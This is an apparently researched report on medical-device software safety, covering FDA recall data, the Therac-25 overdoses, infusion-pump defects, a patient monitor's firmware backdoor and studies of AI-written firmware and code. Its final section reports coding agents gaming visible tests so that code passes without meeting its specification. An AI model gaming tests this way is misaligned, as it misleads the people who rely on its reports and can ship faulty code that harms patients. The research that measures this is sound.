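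"Software design" is also a broad label. The FDA's list of root causes has separate entries for software changes, software deployment and the environment in which the software runs, but none for an ordinary coding error. A pump recall would probably be classified as software design whether the specification never mentioned repeated orders or the programmer mishandled them. The manufacturer usually determines the cause in its own investigation, and the FDA checks it for plausibility.

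Older records sometimes contain more detail. Wallace and Kuhn identified the type of fault in 342 software recalls. Faulty logic accounted for 43% and wrong calculations for 24%. In 109 cases the description was detailed enough to show what would have triggered the failure, and in all but three of these a single condition or a pair of conditions was enough. The most complicated failure needed four conditions: a patient had requested a dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged.

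A device with 20 settings of ten values each has 10²⁰ combinations, but about 180 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values. Wallace and Kuhn concluded that testing every pair could have caught 98% of the cases described in detail before release. This is encouraging for pump makers, whoever writes the code. But the other 233 descriptions were too vague to judge, and many read only "software error". Faults that need a rare combination of events are harder to explain, so they may well be over-represented among the vague descriptions.

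### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Several teams have asked whether devices with better clinical evidence have fewer recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 devices on the FDA's list against its recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, in 182 recall events. The team counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so one problem affecting several devices counted several times.

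Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance. Short follow-up explains part of this, since a device cleared two years ago cannot yet have had a recall in its fifth year. Using a method that allows for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices would avoid recall for one year and 91.8% for five. On those figures, about two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years had their first recall in year one, so the early cluster looks real.

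Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Because recalls were uncommon, the risk was a little less than 2.8 times as high. Companies listed on a stock market made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their odds of recall were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Listed companies also sell far more units and have larger departments for handling complaints, which may partly explain the difference. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use or for whether a device included hardware.

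The second omission is important. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, whose count of clinical studies the previous section described. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices by the end of August 2024.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
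| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Study information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Ren and colleagues then estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. They express the results as hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. The ratio for software combined with hardware was 4.45, with a 95% credible interval of 1.92 to 10.66. This is the clearest result in the study, but it provides little information about firmware, because a scanner can have physical faults that a program on a hospital computer cannot. The recalls of AI-enabled devices that Lin and colleagues listed include ones for a cracked handle, a faulty lock and the wrong grease.

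The hazard ratio for missing study information was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still report that missing information was associated with a higher hazard of recall, because the test they set in advance required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. A result that barely passed this test would leave a one in five chance that the true ratio was 1 or lower.

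The threefold gap between devices with and without a clinical study also shrinks in the model. For a typical radiology machine with no reported problems, the estimated risk of a recall in the first year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. The adjustment for hardware and other characteristics may explain some of the narrowing, as may the statistical method, which pulls weak effects towards zero. With 43 recalls and more than 30 variables, the analysis could not have measured a moderate effect precisely.

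Recalls of high-risk devices are also evidence against a simple link between evidence and recalls. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which devices with premarket approval had three times the recall risk of devices cleared through 510(k), and seven times the risk of a class I recall. This does not mean that trials make devices worse, because high-risk devices do more harm when they fail, and companies and regulators watch them more closely. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on a *JAMA* study in which more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade had serious recalls. The researchers found no major characteristic that consistently predicted which devices would be recalled.

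A company that looks hard for faults and corrects them promptly will have more recalls than one that ignores complaints. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their count depends partly on how companies describe their corrections. There is suggestive evidence that clinical studies reduce recalls for AI-enabled devices as a group, but the evidence is weak for any particular device.

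Adverse-event reports are a poor guide to these recalls. Lin and colleagues studied 691 devices and found 489 reports in MAUDE, all about 36 of the devices. The reports included 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Companies had recalled 39% of the devices with reports, compared with 4% of the others, so a report is a useful warning when there is one. But Ren and colleagues could match MAUDE reports to only 14 of their 43 recalled devices. Some of the other 29 may have had reports under a different name, since the team searched by device and manufacturer names.

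Cohen (2025) describes a review of MAUDE reports on about 950 devices with AI or machine-learning functions, and concludes that the existing system is "insufficient" for assessing their safety and effectiveness. This seems plausible for software that reads scans. If the software and the doctor both miss a small bleed, nobody sees a malfunction to report. Insulin pumps are easier to monitor because a large overdose usually causes symptoms within hours.

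### Frequent changes and recalls

Manufacturers often change firmware after a device goes on sale, so how changes affect recalls matters for pumps. Dubin and colleagues studied this effect in high-risk devices, whose makers must ask the FDA to approve many kinds of change through a "supplement" to the original approval. They followed 373 devices approved between 2008 and 2019, which had accumulated 10,776 supplements by the end of 2021, with a median of 2.5 per device per year. Companies had recalled 97 of the devices, or 26%.

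Each additional supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall (95% confidence interval 15% to 44%) and a 32% higher risk of a class I recall. The analysis used the square root of the running total of supplements, so compounding the 28% for a device with dozens of changes would be wrong.

Dubin and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot prove that changes cause recalls. A device that many hospitals use heavily could receive both more improvements and more complaints. Two-thirds of the supplements concerned manufacturing processes such as sterilisation, and only 15% concerned the design or components. Software design accounted for 21 of the 193 recalls, including two of the 43 in class I. The result is consistent with the older FDA finding that most software defects behind recalls arose during maintenance, but it is much weaker evidence about software than that finding.

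Nobody outside the companies could repeat this study for insulin pumps cleared through 510(k), because there is no public count of firmware changes to compare with the recalls. If language models make it easy to rewrite firmware every month, the FDA's databases will not show the faster pace.

### Security problems in the databases

Attackers exploit flaws on purpose, so a security flaw may cause no harm for years and then harm many people at once. Kramer and colleagues tested whether the FDA's databases could detect such flaws. They searched about nine years of recalls for "security" and "privacy" and found one recall, which concerned access to the settings of a radiotherapy console. They also reviewed nearly 1,000 problem terms in MAUDE and found three that might cover security or privacy.

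Nine reports from 2000 to 2011 carried one of those three terms. Four were labelled as a computer security problem, but three of these were about worn hip or knee implants, and the fourth, about a powered wheelchair, contained no description. Five were labelled as a patient data issue, and only one clearly involved security or privacy. In that case, a system for monitoring heart implants had sent a patient's data to a practice that no longer treated the patient. No reports carried the third term, for unauthorised access. Yet by then hospitals had hundreds of confirmed cases of ordinary computer viruses infecting medical devices.

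One member of the team also sent the FDA a report about a software vulnerability in an automated defibrillator, to see what would happen. The report took nine months to appear in MAUDE, whereas attackers often exploit a newly discovered flaw within hours. Real-time publication in AEMS should shorten that delay. A larger problem is that reporters have to describe an event, and a vulnerability that nobody has yet exploited has not caused one. Finding no reports of security problems with a pump is therefore almost no evidence that it is secure.

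### No record of who or what wrote the code

Neither MAUDE nor the recall database has a field for whether a person or a machine wrote a device's code. If a language model introduced the double-dose fault, the recall would probably list the cause as "software design", just as it would if an engineer had introduced it. The company might mention the model in its description of the cause, but it is not required to, and these descriptions are often a single sentence. These data cannot yet support a comparison between machine-generated and human-written firmware, and a lack of recalls attributed to model-written code would be very weak evidence that such code is safe.

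Recalls of AI-enabled devices cannot provide the missing comparison between machine-generated and human-written code. Lee, Ren, Chen and their colleagues all selected devices from the FDA's list, which includes devices regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote their ordinary code.

A new field would help only if the FDA also knew how many people used each version. Even then, a model's record would depend on where companies chose to use it. The record would look too good if they used the model first for menus and data displays and kept engineers on the dosing code, and too bad if they used it mainly to patch old, troublesome programs.

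## Investigations in which someone examined the code

Recall records usually describe a software fault in only a few words, such as "software design". Someone has to examine the program to learn how the fault worked, and that rarely happens until a device has hurt people or aroused suspicion. Three well-documented investigations involved a radiotherapy machine, infusion pumps and a patient monitor.

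### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25. The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. Eleven machines went to hospitals in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Their case histories support three deaths, although the National Research Council puts the number above five.

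Hospitals had used the machine since 1983, apparently without incident. The cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the risk of an overdose was below about 1 in 170 per patient.

When patients were injured, AECL and the hospitals explained the injuries away. A woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). A typical single dose is about 200. AECL's engineers told him that the malfunction he suspected was impossible. In Hamilton, Ontario, the display read "no dose" after the machine shut down, so the operator pressed the proceed key four more times. AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected a switch that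 sensed the turntable's position. It modified the design and claimed to have made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited this claim to explain why they had not suspected an overdose when a patient developed a striped burn.

In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered too low a dose, so she continued the treatment. The patient felt something like an electric shock, and he died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and suggested that the building had an electrical problem. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who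 also died.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the message themselves. The overdose depended on how fast she typed. Hager established this without seeing any code, but AECL's description of the program to the FDA was needed to explain it:

1. The operator entered the prescription and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program set a flag to mark data entry as complete.
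2. One routine read the mode, which was still "x", and chose the beam settings for X-rays. It then started to set the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. During those eight seconds, the program ran a delay routine several times. That routine checked for edits only while a second flag was on, and its first run turned the flag off. The program therefore missed any edit made during the later runs.
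4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen. A separate part of the program read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The first routine found data entry still marked as complete, and the program moved on without reading the mode again.
6. The operator turned on the beam. It fired with X-ray settings while the turntable was in position for electrons, and no part of the program compared the two.

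Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first. The Therac-25's tasks shared memory without proper coordination, so the same kind of fault could exist elsewhere in the program. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and he died in April.

Leveson and Turner describe how AECL's engineers spent a week on the Yakima machine's hardware before they turned to the software. By examining the program, they found a fault that investigators had been unable to reproduce by running the machine. The program added one to a counter each time it ran through its set-up checks, and any value other than zero meant that it still had to check the turntable. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had pressed a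 button at exactly that moment, with the turntable in the wrong position.

Even so, nobody established which errors caused the first three overdoses, although an FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the one in Yakima in 1987. In February 1987 another official wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail, and pointed to two other hazardous features. The FDA therefore insisted on hardware protection as well as software corrections. AECL added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and a separate sensor for the turntable. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, more than a year before anyone found the faulty counter.

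Development records would have given an earlier warning. According to Leveson and Turner, one person wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, with very little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then admitted under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. A 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. When the FDA asked for a test plan in 1986, AECL replied that no single plan existed.

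### Blown fuses on an earlier machine

The Therac-25's software was based on a program for an older machine, the Therac-6, and reused routines from another, the Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, checked whether the Therac-20 had the same fault. His centre taught students on its Therac-20, and whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, then the problem stopped for months. Borger found that new students edited the settings in unusual ways, and some of their sequences set off the same bug that had killed patients in Tyler.

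On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because independent circuits monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The Therac-20's clean safety record was good evidence that the machine as a whole was safe, but it was misleading about whether the code would be safe on a machine without those circuits.

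A reviewer who found the Therac-20's bug could not have told from the program alone whether it would blow a fuse or kill someone. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson (2017) argues that safety belongs to the whole system and that nobody can determine it from the software alone. Like the National Research Council's committee, she blames flawed requirements for most software-related accidents, so the Therac-25's coding errors were unusual.

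### Infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver fluids such as painkillers, nutrients and insulin at a controlled rate. According to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 adverse-event reports on them from 2005 to 2009. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) puts the deaths in those reports at more than 500. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in that period, 14 of them in class I, the most serious. The problems occurred across manufacturers and types of pump. The FDA concluded that many came from poor design and engineering, and admitted that dealing with them one at a time had not worked.

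The reports showed a widespread problem, but they could not show how many defects remained in the pumps' software. On the agency's website, FDA engineers shared the National Research Council committee's doubts about relying on process reviews and system tests. They recommended static analysis, in which a tool examines source code without running it. The tool follows possible paths through the program and looks for patterns that suggest an error, such as an instruction that writes more data than the reserved memory can hold.

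Medical Design Briefs' *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects* reports that FDA investigators used a static analysis tool, CodeSonar, on a widely used device that had failed, which NASA identifies as a commercial infusion pump. Its program had 200,000 lines, and the manufacturer already knew of 118 bugs from complaints. The tool found 82 of them and another 45 that nobody had reported. A vice-president of the company that sells the tool wrote the article, and some of the 45 errors may have been harmless. Still, comparing the tool's findings with a list of known bugs is a fair test, and it shows that the tool missed 36 known bugs and that many defects had not come to light through complaints.

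The FDA also tried to help manufacturers before they wrote their code. It worked with the University of Pennsylvania and a Fraunhofer research centre in Maryland on a generic infusion pump. *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues, 2007) describes this work for pumps that let patients give themselves pain relief. The project published a sample hazard analysis and a set of safety requirements for others to adapt. An engineer using this approach builds a precise model of the pump's behaviour, checks that it meets the requirements, then derives the code from the model and proves that the two match. FDA researchers and their colleagues later published a similar hazard analysis for insulin pumps. A company could use this method to prevent the double-dose fault, provided that its model allowed for a lost confirmation message.

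Reading the code would not have revealed some of the pump failures. In one of the FDA's examples, the screen did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If the pump expected kilograms, a nurse who entered 154 for a 154-pound patient would set a weight-based dose at 2.2 times the correct amount. This could happen even if the program met its specification. Finding the problem requires watching nurses use the pump, so the FDA's 2010 draft guidance asked for tests in the settings where people would use it.

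The same initiative introduced safety assurance cases, which apply the idea of a dependability case to pumps by linking each hazard to a safeguard and to evidence that the safeguard works. In August 2010 an FDA branch chief judged manufacturers' early attempts inadequate, according to The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). The FDA (2014) kept its request for these cases in its final guidance of December 2014, reasoning that manufacturers could correct many design problems during verification and validation.

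The FDA piloted a new submission format with 30 submissions from April 2010 to August 2012. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that the format led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn applications. Manufacturers took longer to answer questions, while the FDA's own review time did not change significantly. These results concern the review process and do not show whether pumps became safer.

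Recalls do not settle that question either. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) covers 70 class I recalls from 2001 to 2017. More than half came between 2012 and 2015, after the initiative had begun. The FDA had started inspecting all 20 registered pump makers in November 2011, so closer scrutiny may have uncovered more old defects.

Gao and colleagues classified 65 causes as failures of the device itself, of which 17 (26%) were in software, 45 were in hardware and three were unclear. Six further causes involved interactions between operators and devices, including four problems with the controls. The software share depends heavily on who classifies the causes, because the FDA's records listed "software design" as the cause of only six of the 70 recalls. Gao and colleagues worked from recall notices and did not examine any programs. Even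 by their higher count, a perfect code review would not have prevented most of these recalls.

### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Other companies resell it under their own names. On 30 January 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned hospitals about its firmware, which CISA had examined after an outside researcher reported a problem.

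CISA's analysts found that a networked patient monitor tried to reach a fixed internet address belonging to a university with no evident connection to the device. The monitor could send patient data to that address, and could also fetch files from it and run them without checking that they were genuine. Someone who controlled the address could in principle have changed the monitor's software to display false readings, which might have led a nurse or doctor to give the wrong treatment.

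The FDA knew of no injuries, deaths or security incidents connected with these flaws. Neither a clinical trial nor adverse-event reports would have revealed them, because the monitor could measure heart rate correctly while open to attack.

CISA called the feature a backdoor, a hidden way into the device, and noted that it did not check files, track versions or leave a log, as an ordinary update system would. When Contec supplied revised firmware, CISA found that the feature was still there. The security company Claroty then did its own analysis and doubted that Contec had meant harm. Contec had openly told hospitals in its manual to give that address to the computer running its central monitoring software, on their own internal network. By Claroty's account, the monitor was meant to connect to the hospital's own server, and Contec had carelessly chosen an address that belonged to somebody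 else.

Claroty's explanation is more plausible than a secret plot, because someone planning to spy would be unlikely to publish the address in the manual. But the flaw was dangerous whatever Contec intended, because a monitor in a hospital without such a server could try to contact the real address on the internet. Analysts could tell what the monitor could do by examining the firmware, but they needed the manual to find a likely reason for it. They worked from the firmware as installed, so they did not need Contec's source code.

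### What these cases can establish

One case is enough to prove that a kind of failure happens. The Therac-25 showed that a medical device can be used safely for years and still have faulty code, and the Contec warning showed that a device can be insecure even if no injuries have been reported.

The cases are very weak evidence of how common such failures are, because investigators chose the devices after something had gone wrong or looked suspicious. The pump with 118 known bugs may have been typical or unusually bad. A regulator could find out by choosing devices at random, including those with no complaints, and examining all of them in the same way.

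Investigators also had hindsight. AECL's engineers looked for an error in the program's turntable checks because a patient had a burn that matched the wrong turntable position. A reviewer who opened the same program in 1983 would not have had that clue. A routine review would therefore probably find less than these investigations did, at least when a person reads the code.

These accounts can be unreliable. The National Research Council notes that failed software leaves nothing like a broken part to examine, and that the people who understand it may all work for the manufacturer, which has an interest in the result. Leveson and Turner had to rely on AECL's description of the timing fault and found that it left some questions unanswered.

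### Should regulators routinely review source code?

The best argument for routine review is that it can find hazards before they harm patients. The tool that the FDA used on the failed pump found 45 errors that no user had reported, and the Contec flaw had produced no reports. Outside reviewers might also be less swayed by a manufacturer's confidence in its own product. Such confidence delayed the Therac-25 investigation by months. Leveson and Turner quote a proposal by J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute, who wanted an independent panel to analyse the safety of the whole machine before hospitals used any new type of accelerator.

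The most obvious obstacle to examining code is the time it takes. Jones, Jetley and Abraham (2010), in *A Formal Methods-based verification approach to medical device software analysis*, wrote that infusion pumps may have more than 170,000 lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 850 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to read that much code once. Tools can shorten this. Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis* reports that FDA staff used CodeSonar to find more than 100 defects in one device in 210 person-hours. At that rate, 1,000 submissions a year would occupy about 120 full-time analysts, before anyone looked at later updates. Better tools have probably reduced the time needed since then, but somebody still has to decide which warnings matter.

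Manufacturers also regard source code as a trade secret. AECL refused to show its code to the hospitals that used the Therac-25, even after the overdoses. A regulator can promise confidentiality, but an attacker could steal any additional copy of the code. In 2010 the FDA offered to analyse pump makers' code before they applied for clearance. A company can also run the analysis itself and send in the results. Raoul Jetley, an FDA software specialist, told Medical Device Network that the agency encouraged static analysis but would not require any particular technique.

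The third objection is that reading large programs may find too little to justify the effort. The tool missed nearly a third of the pump's known bugs, and a perfect one would still have missed the confusing weight screen and the problems behind most of the class I recalls that Gao and colleagues studied. An official scheme can also come to rely on paperwork, as did the security certification that Windows 2000 passed. The National Research Council explains that vendors usually hired a contractor to review the source code and documents and write the required evidence. A separate team then read that evidence and could recommend certification without understanding the product in depth.

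A government review could also weaken the manufacturer's sense of responsibility. Leveson and Turner warn that overly strict standards can shift responsibility from the company to the government. A pump maker whose code had passed an FDA audit might check its next version less carefully, and could point to the audit if a patient died.

These objections are convincing against a rule that the FDA must read every program in full. They are much weaker against examining code after an unexplained injury or closely reviewing the small part of a pump's firmware that limits the dose, and weaker against searching for security flaws such as the one in the Contec monitor.

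## Studies of machine-generated code

A reviewer who doesn't have time to read a whole program might instead trust the tool that produced it. Engineers already trust some code generators, but only under strict conditions, which are a useful standard for judging language models.

### Code generators with fixed rules

Carmakers have generated code by rule since the late 1980s and 1990s, as Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues note in *Generation and Verification* (2026). An engineer draws the controller as a diagram in a tool such as Simulink or SCADE. Each block does one simple job, such as adding two signals or holding a value until the next cycle, and lines carry signals from block to block. The generator checks that connected blocks agree on data types and timing, then sorts them so that each one runs after the blocks that feed it. It replaces every block with a fixed piece of C and wraps the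 result in a function that the device runs once per cycle. In a pump, the block that caps a dose might always become this line:

`dose = (request > MAX_DOSE) ? MAX_DOSE : request;`

The line means "use the requested dose unless it exceeds the maximum". With the same settings, a diagram always produces the same C code, and an engineer can trace each line back to a block.

Aviation has formal rules for relying on such tools. Under DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, a developer must qualify a tool that replaces or reduces a required check if nobody verifies the tool's output. A companion document from 2011, DO-330, explains how and sets five levels of qualification. The strictest applies to a generator that writes code for the most critical flight software, and it requires the generator's maker to specify, design, review and test it about as rigorously as the flight software itself. The lightest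 covers tools that cannot put an error into the aircraft but might miss one, such as a program that measures how much of the code the tests have run. Ansys, the company behind SCADE, sells a generator that meets the strictest level. Its customers can skip some reviews of the generated C, but they still have to check the diagram, because the generator will carry any mistake in it over into the code.

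The University of Pennsylvania researchers who developed a generic infusion pump with the FDA also generated pacemaker code from a checked design. They modeled the pacemaker as a set of states with timed transitions between them. For example, the pacemaker waits a set time after each heartbeat and sends a pulse if no natural beat arrives. A program called a model checker then searched the states the design could reach for any that broke a safety rule, such as too long a gap between beats. Once the design passed, other tools translated it into C. The researchers still had to test the timing on real hardware, because steps that take no time in the model take some time on a chip.

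Qualification works because a generator has a limited set of rules. If the rule for the dose cap is right, it is right in every diagram that uses it, so the generator's maker can test it once for all customers. A language model builds code piece by piece from learned probabilities, so it has no such rule to test, and two identical requests can produce different programs. Turning off the randomness would make the output repeatable but not necessarily correct, and a small change in the wording of a request could still lead to a different design.

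The input is also less exact than a diagram. An English instruction to "ignore repeated orders" does not specify whether two equal orders a minute apart are a repeat or a wearer adding insulin for dessert, which someone drawing a diagram would have to decide.

DO-178C also allows a company to use a code-generating tool without qualifying it, if the company verifies the generated code as thoroughly as handwritten code. Device makers validate their tools under different rules, but the same reasoning applies. It then matters how often a model's code is wrong and how many of the errors the checks catch.

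### Experiments on firmware

*EmbedAgent* (June 2025) found that the best models struggled with even fairly basic firmware tasks. Results have improved greatly since. The most informative recent experiment is *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 598 tasks for small hobbyist circuit boards, such as a keypad lock or a water-level display. The boards were simulated, but the simulator ran the same compiled program that would go onto a real chip. Each task had hidden tests that changed the inputs at set times and checked the hardware's response. For example, a test might raise the temperature to 31 °C, press a button, and check the display and the alarm light. To check the simulator, the team ran 60 of the programs on physical boards, and 59 behaved as they had in simulation.

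Each model worked as an agent that could edit files and run tools over many steps. When the agents could only compile their code, 99.7% of the programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed the hidden tests. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% to 39.0% depending on the model. Letting the agents run the program and read its text output raised the overall pass rate only from 79.9% to 80.8%. Letting them also change the inputs and inspect the hardware raised it to 89.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 98.2%, up from about 93% with compiling alone.

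One task shows why reading the output helped so little. The agent had to read ultraviolet and visible light from a single sensor, but it set a wrong control bit, so the sensor never switched to ultraviolet. The program kept reporting zero ultraviolet, which is a normal reading indoors, and the agent accepted it. The error became visible only when the agent could raise the simulated ultraviolet level and see the reading stay at zero.

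With full access to the simulator, the agent still needed to test better. It had run tests in nearly all of the 501 remaining failures, but in 43.1% of them it overlooked a bug that was visible in the simulator's output, and in 34.9% it had tried only normal inputs.

The best model passed 98.2% of the 598 tasks and failed about 11. No engineer reviewed the programs, and a device company that reviews its code should catch many such errors before release. But the hidden tests averaged fewer than five checks per task, so a program that passed them could easily contain a fault that appears once in 10,000 doses.

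Pump firmware also has to keep track of whether it is waiting, delivering, paused or sounding an alarm. Engineers call such a program a state machine. The double-dose fault is a state machine error, in which the pump accepts a repeated order after it has already delivered the dose. In *RealEmbedBench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 5,142 samples of embedded software, 80 of them state machines. The models were reasonably good at drawing up the states and transitions from a description, but clearly weaker at turning them into working code. They also struggled to move programs between operating systems, which a company might want to do when a chip goes out of production. The average pass rate was lowest, at about 17%, for moves from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on average, but newer models have come out since.

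Zinovyeva and colleagues studied code closer to a regulated product. They had Qwen3-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon Nova Pro write new versions of 822 functions in the production software of AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier, working from the original requirements. They then counted violations of rules modelled on industry standards such as MISRA C, which restricts the C language to avoid common errors. The generated C broke fewer rules than the code AUMOVIO's engineers had written, but the models had been given the rules in their instructions, and the checkers only searched for patterns in the text. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute the result to what the checkers reward. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025), five chatbots wrote checksum code that did not comply with MISRA C++, and models have since improved at following such rules.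 Neither experiment tested whether the code behaved correctly in a car.

### Security flaws

In BaxBench, an early benchmark that *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) summarises, attacks succeeded against about half of the generated web programs that worked correctly. Newer agents do better. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Sonnet 5.5 model, five times on each of 48 tasks. When the instructions stressed working code, 94.2% of the programs worked and 87.1% were secure. When the instructions also asked for security, 91.2% were secure but only 88.8% worked.

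The surrounding code can matter far more than the instructions. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory error, such as writing past the end of a reserved area, and asked agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version of each task and lacked it in the other. The researchers then ran an attack known to work on the original error to see whether the agent had repeated it.

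| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, similar code secure | 91% of attempts built and resisted the attack |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, similar code insecure | 42% |
| Average drop across five agents | 35 percentage points |
| Smallest drop | 25 percentage points |

The other agents ran Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3. Warning the agents not to copy bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but did not close it for any of them. Sun and colleagues chose places with a history of errors, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary model-written code is insecure. The effect is still worrying for a pump maker that asks an agent to add a feature to ten-year-old C code, because if the old radio code omits a length check, the new code may omit it too.

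### Working code that reviewers reject

Maintainers may reject code that passes automated tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for real bug reports. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all now more than a year old. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Some patches had poor style, some broke other code and some did not fix the bug. Unlike most programmers, the models had only one attempt and got no feedback.

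A newer test, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), used stricter standards. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, paid open-source maintainers to write tasks and acceptance criteria for their own projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are weighted scores rather than acceptance rates, and a solution that misses any essential criterion scores zero.

Some of the rejected code works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the first version of the benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a new function for printing warnings. For warnings several lines long, it used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but if someone later redirected warnings to a log file, only the first lines would reach it. Reviewers of medical firmware would have good reason to object to such code,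 because the FDA's study of recalls in the 1990s traced most software defects to changes made after the original release.

Other rejections concern faults that could hurt someone. Cognition's criteria penalise an agent that repairs a bug in the place the request mentions but leaves the same bug in similar code nearby. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), which examined 212 model-written changes by hand, also lists partial fixes as a recurring error. For example, an agent might make the pump ignore repeated orders from the phone but leave the fault in the code that handles the pump's own buttons. A rejection does not always mean that the code was bad, however. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined a sample of 306 rejected fixes and found that the most common reason for rejection was that the fix was no longer relevant, for instance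 because another one had replaced it.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

An agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass may produce code that does little beyond passing them, which researchers call reward hacking or test gaming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. A hidden set tested the same features in combination, as they would be in real use. A program that met its specification would pass both sets, so the gap between the two scores measures how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

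The agents included OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, and an open-source agent running models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for larger programs. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size was a weak predictor of any single result. More attempts did not reliably help, and in some settings they made the worst cases worse.

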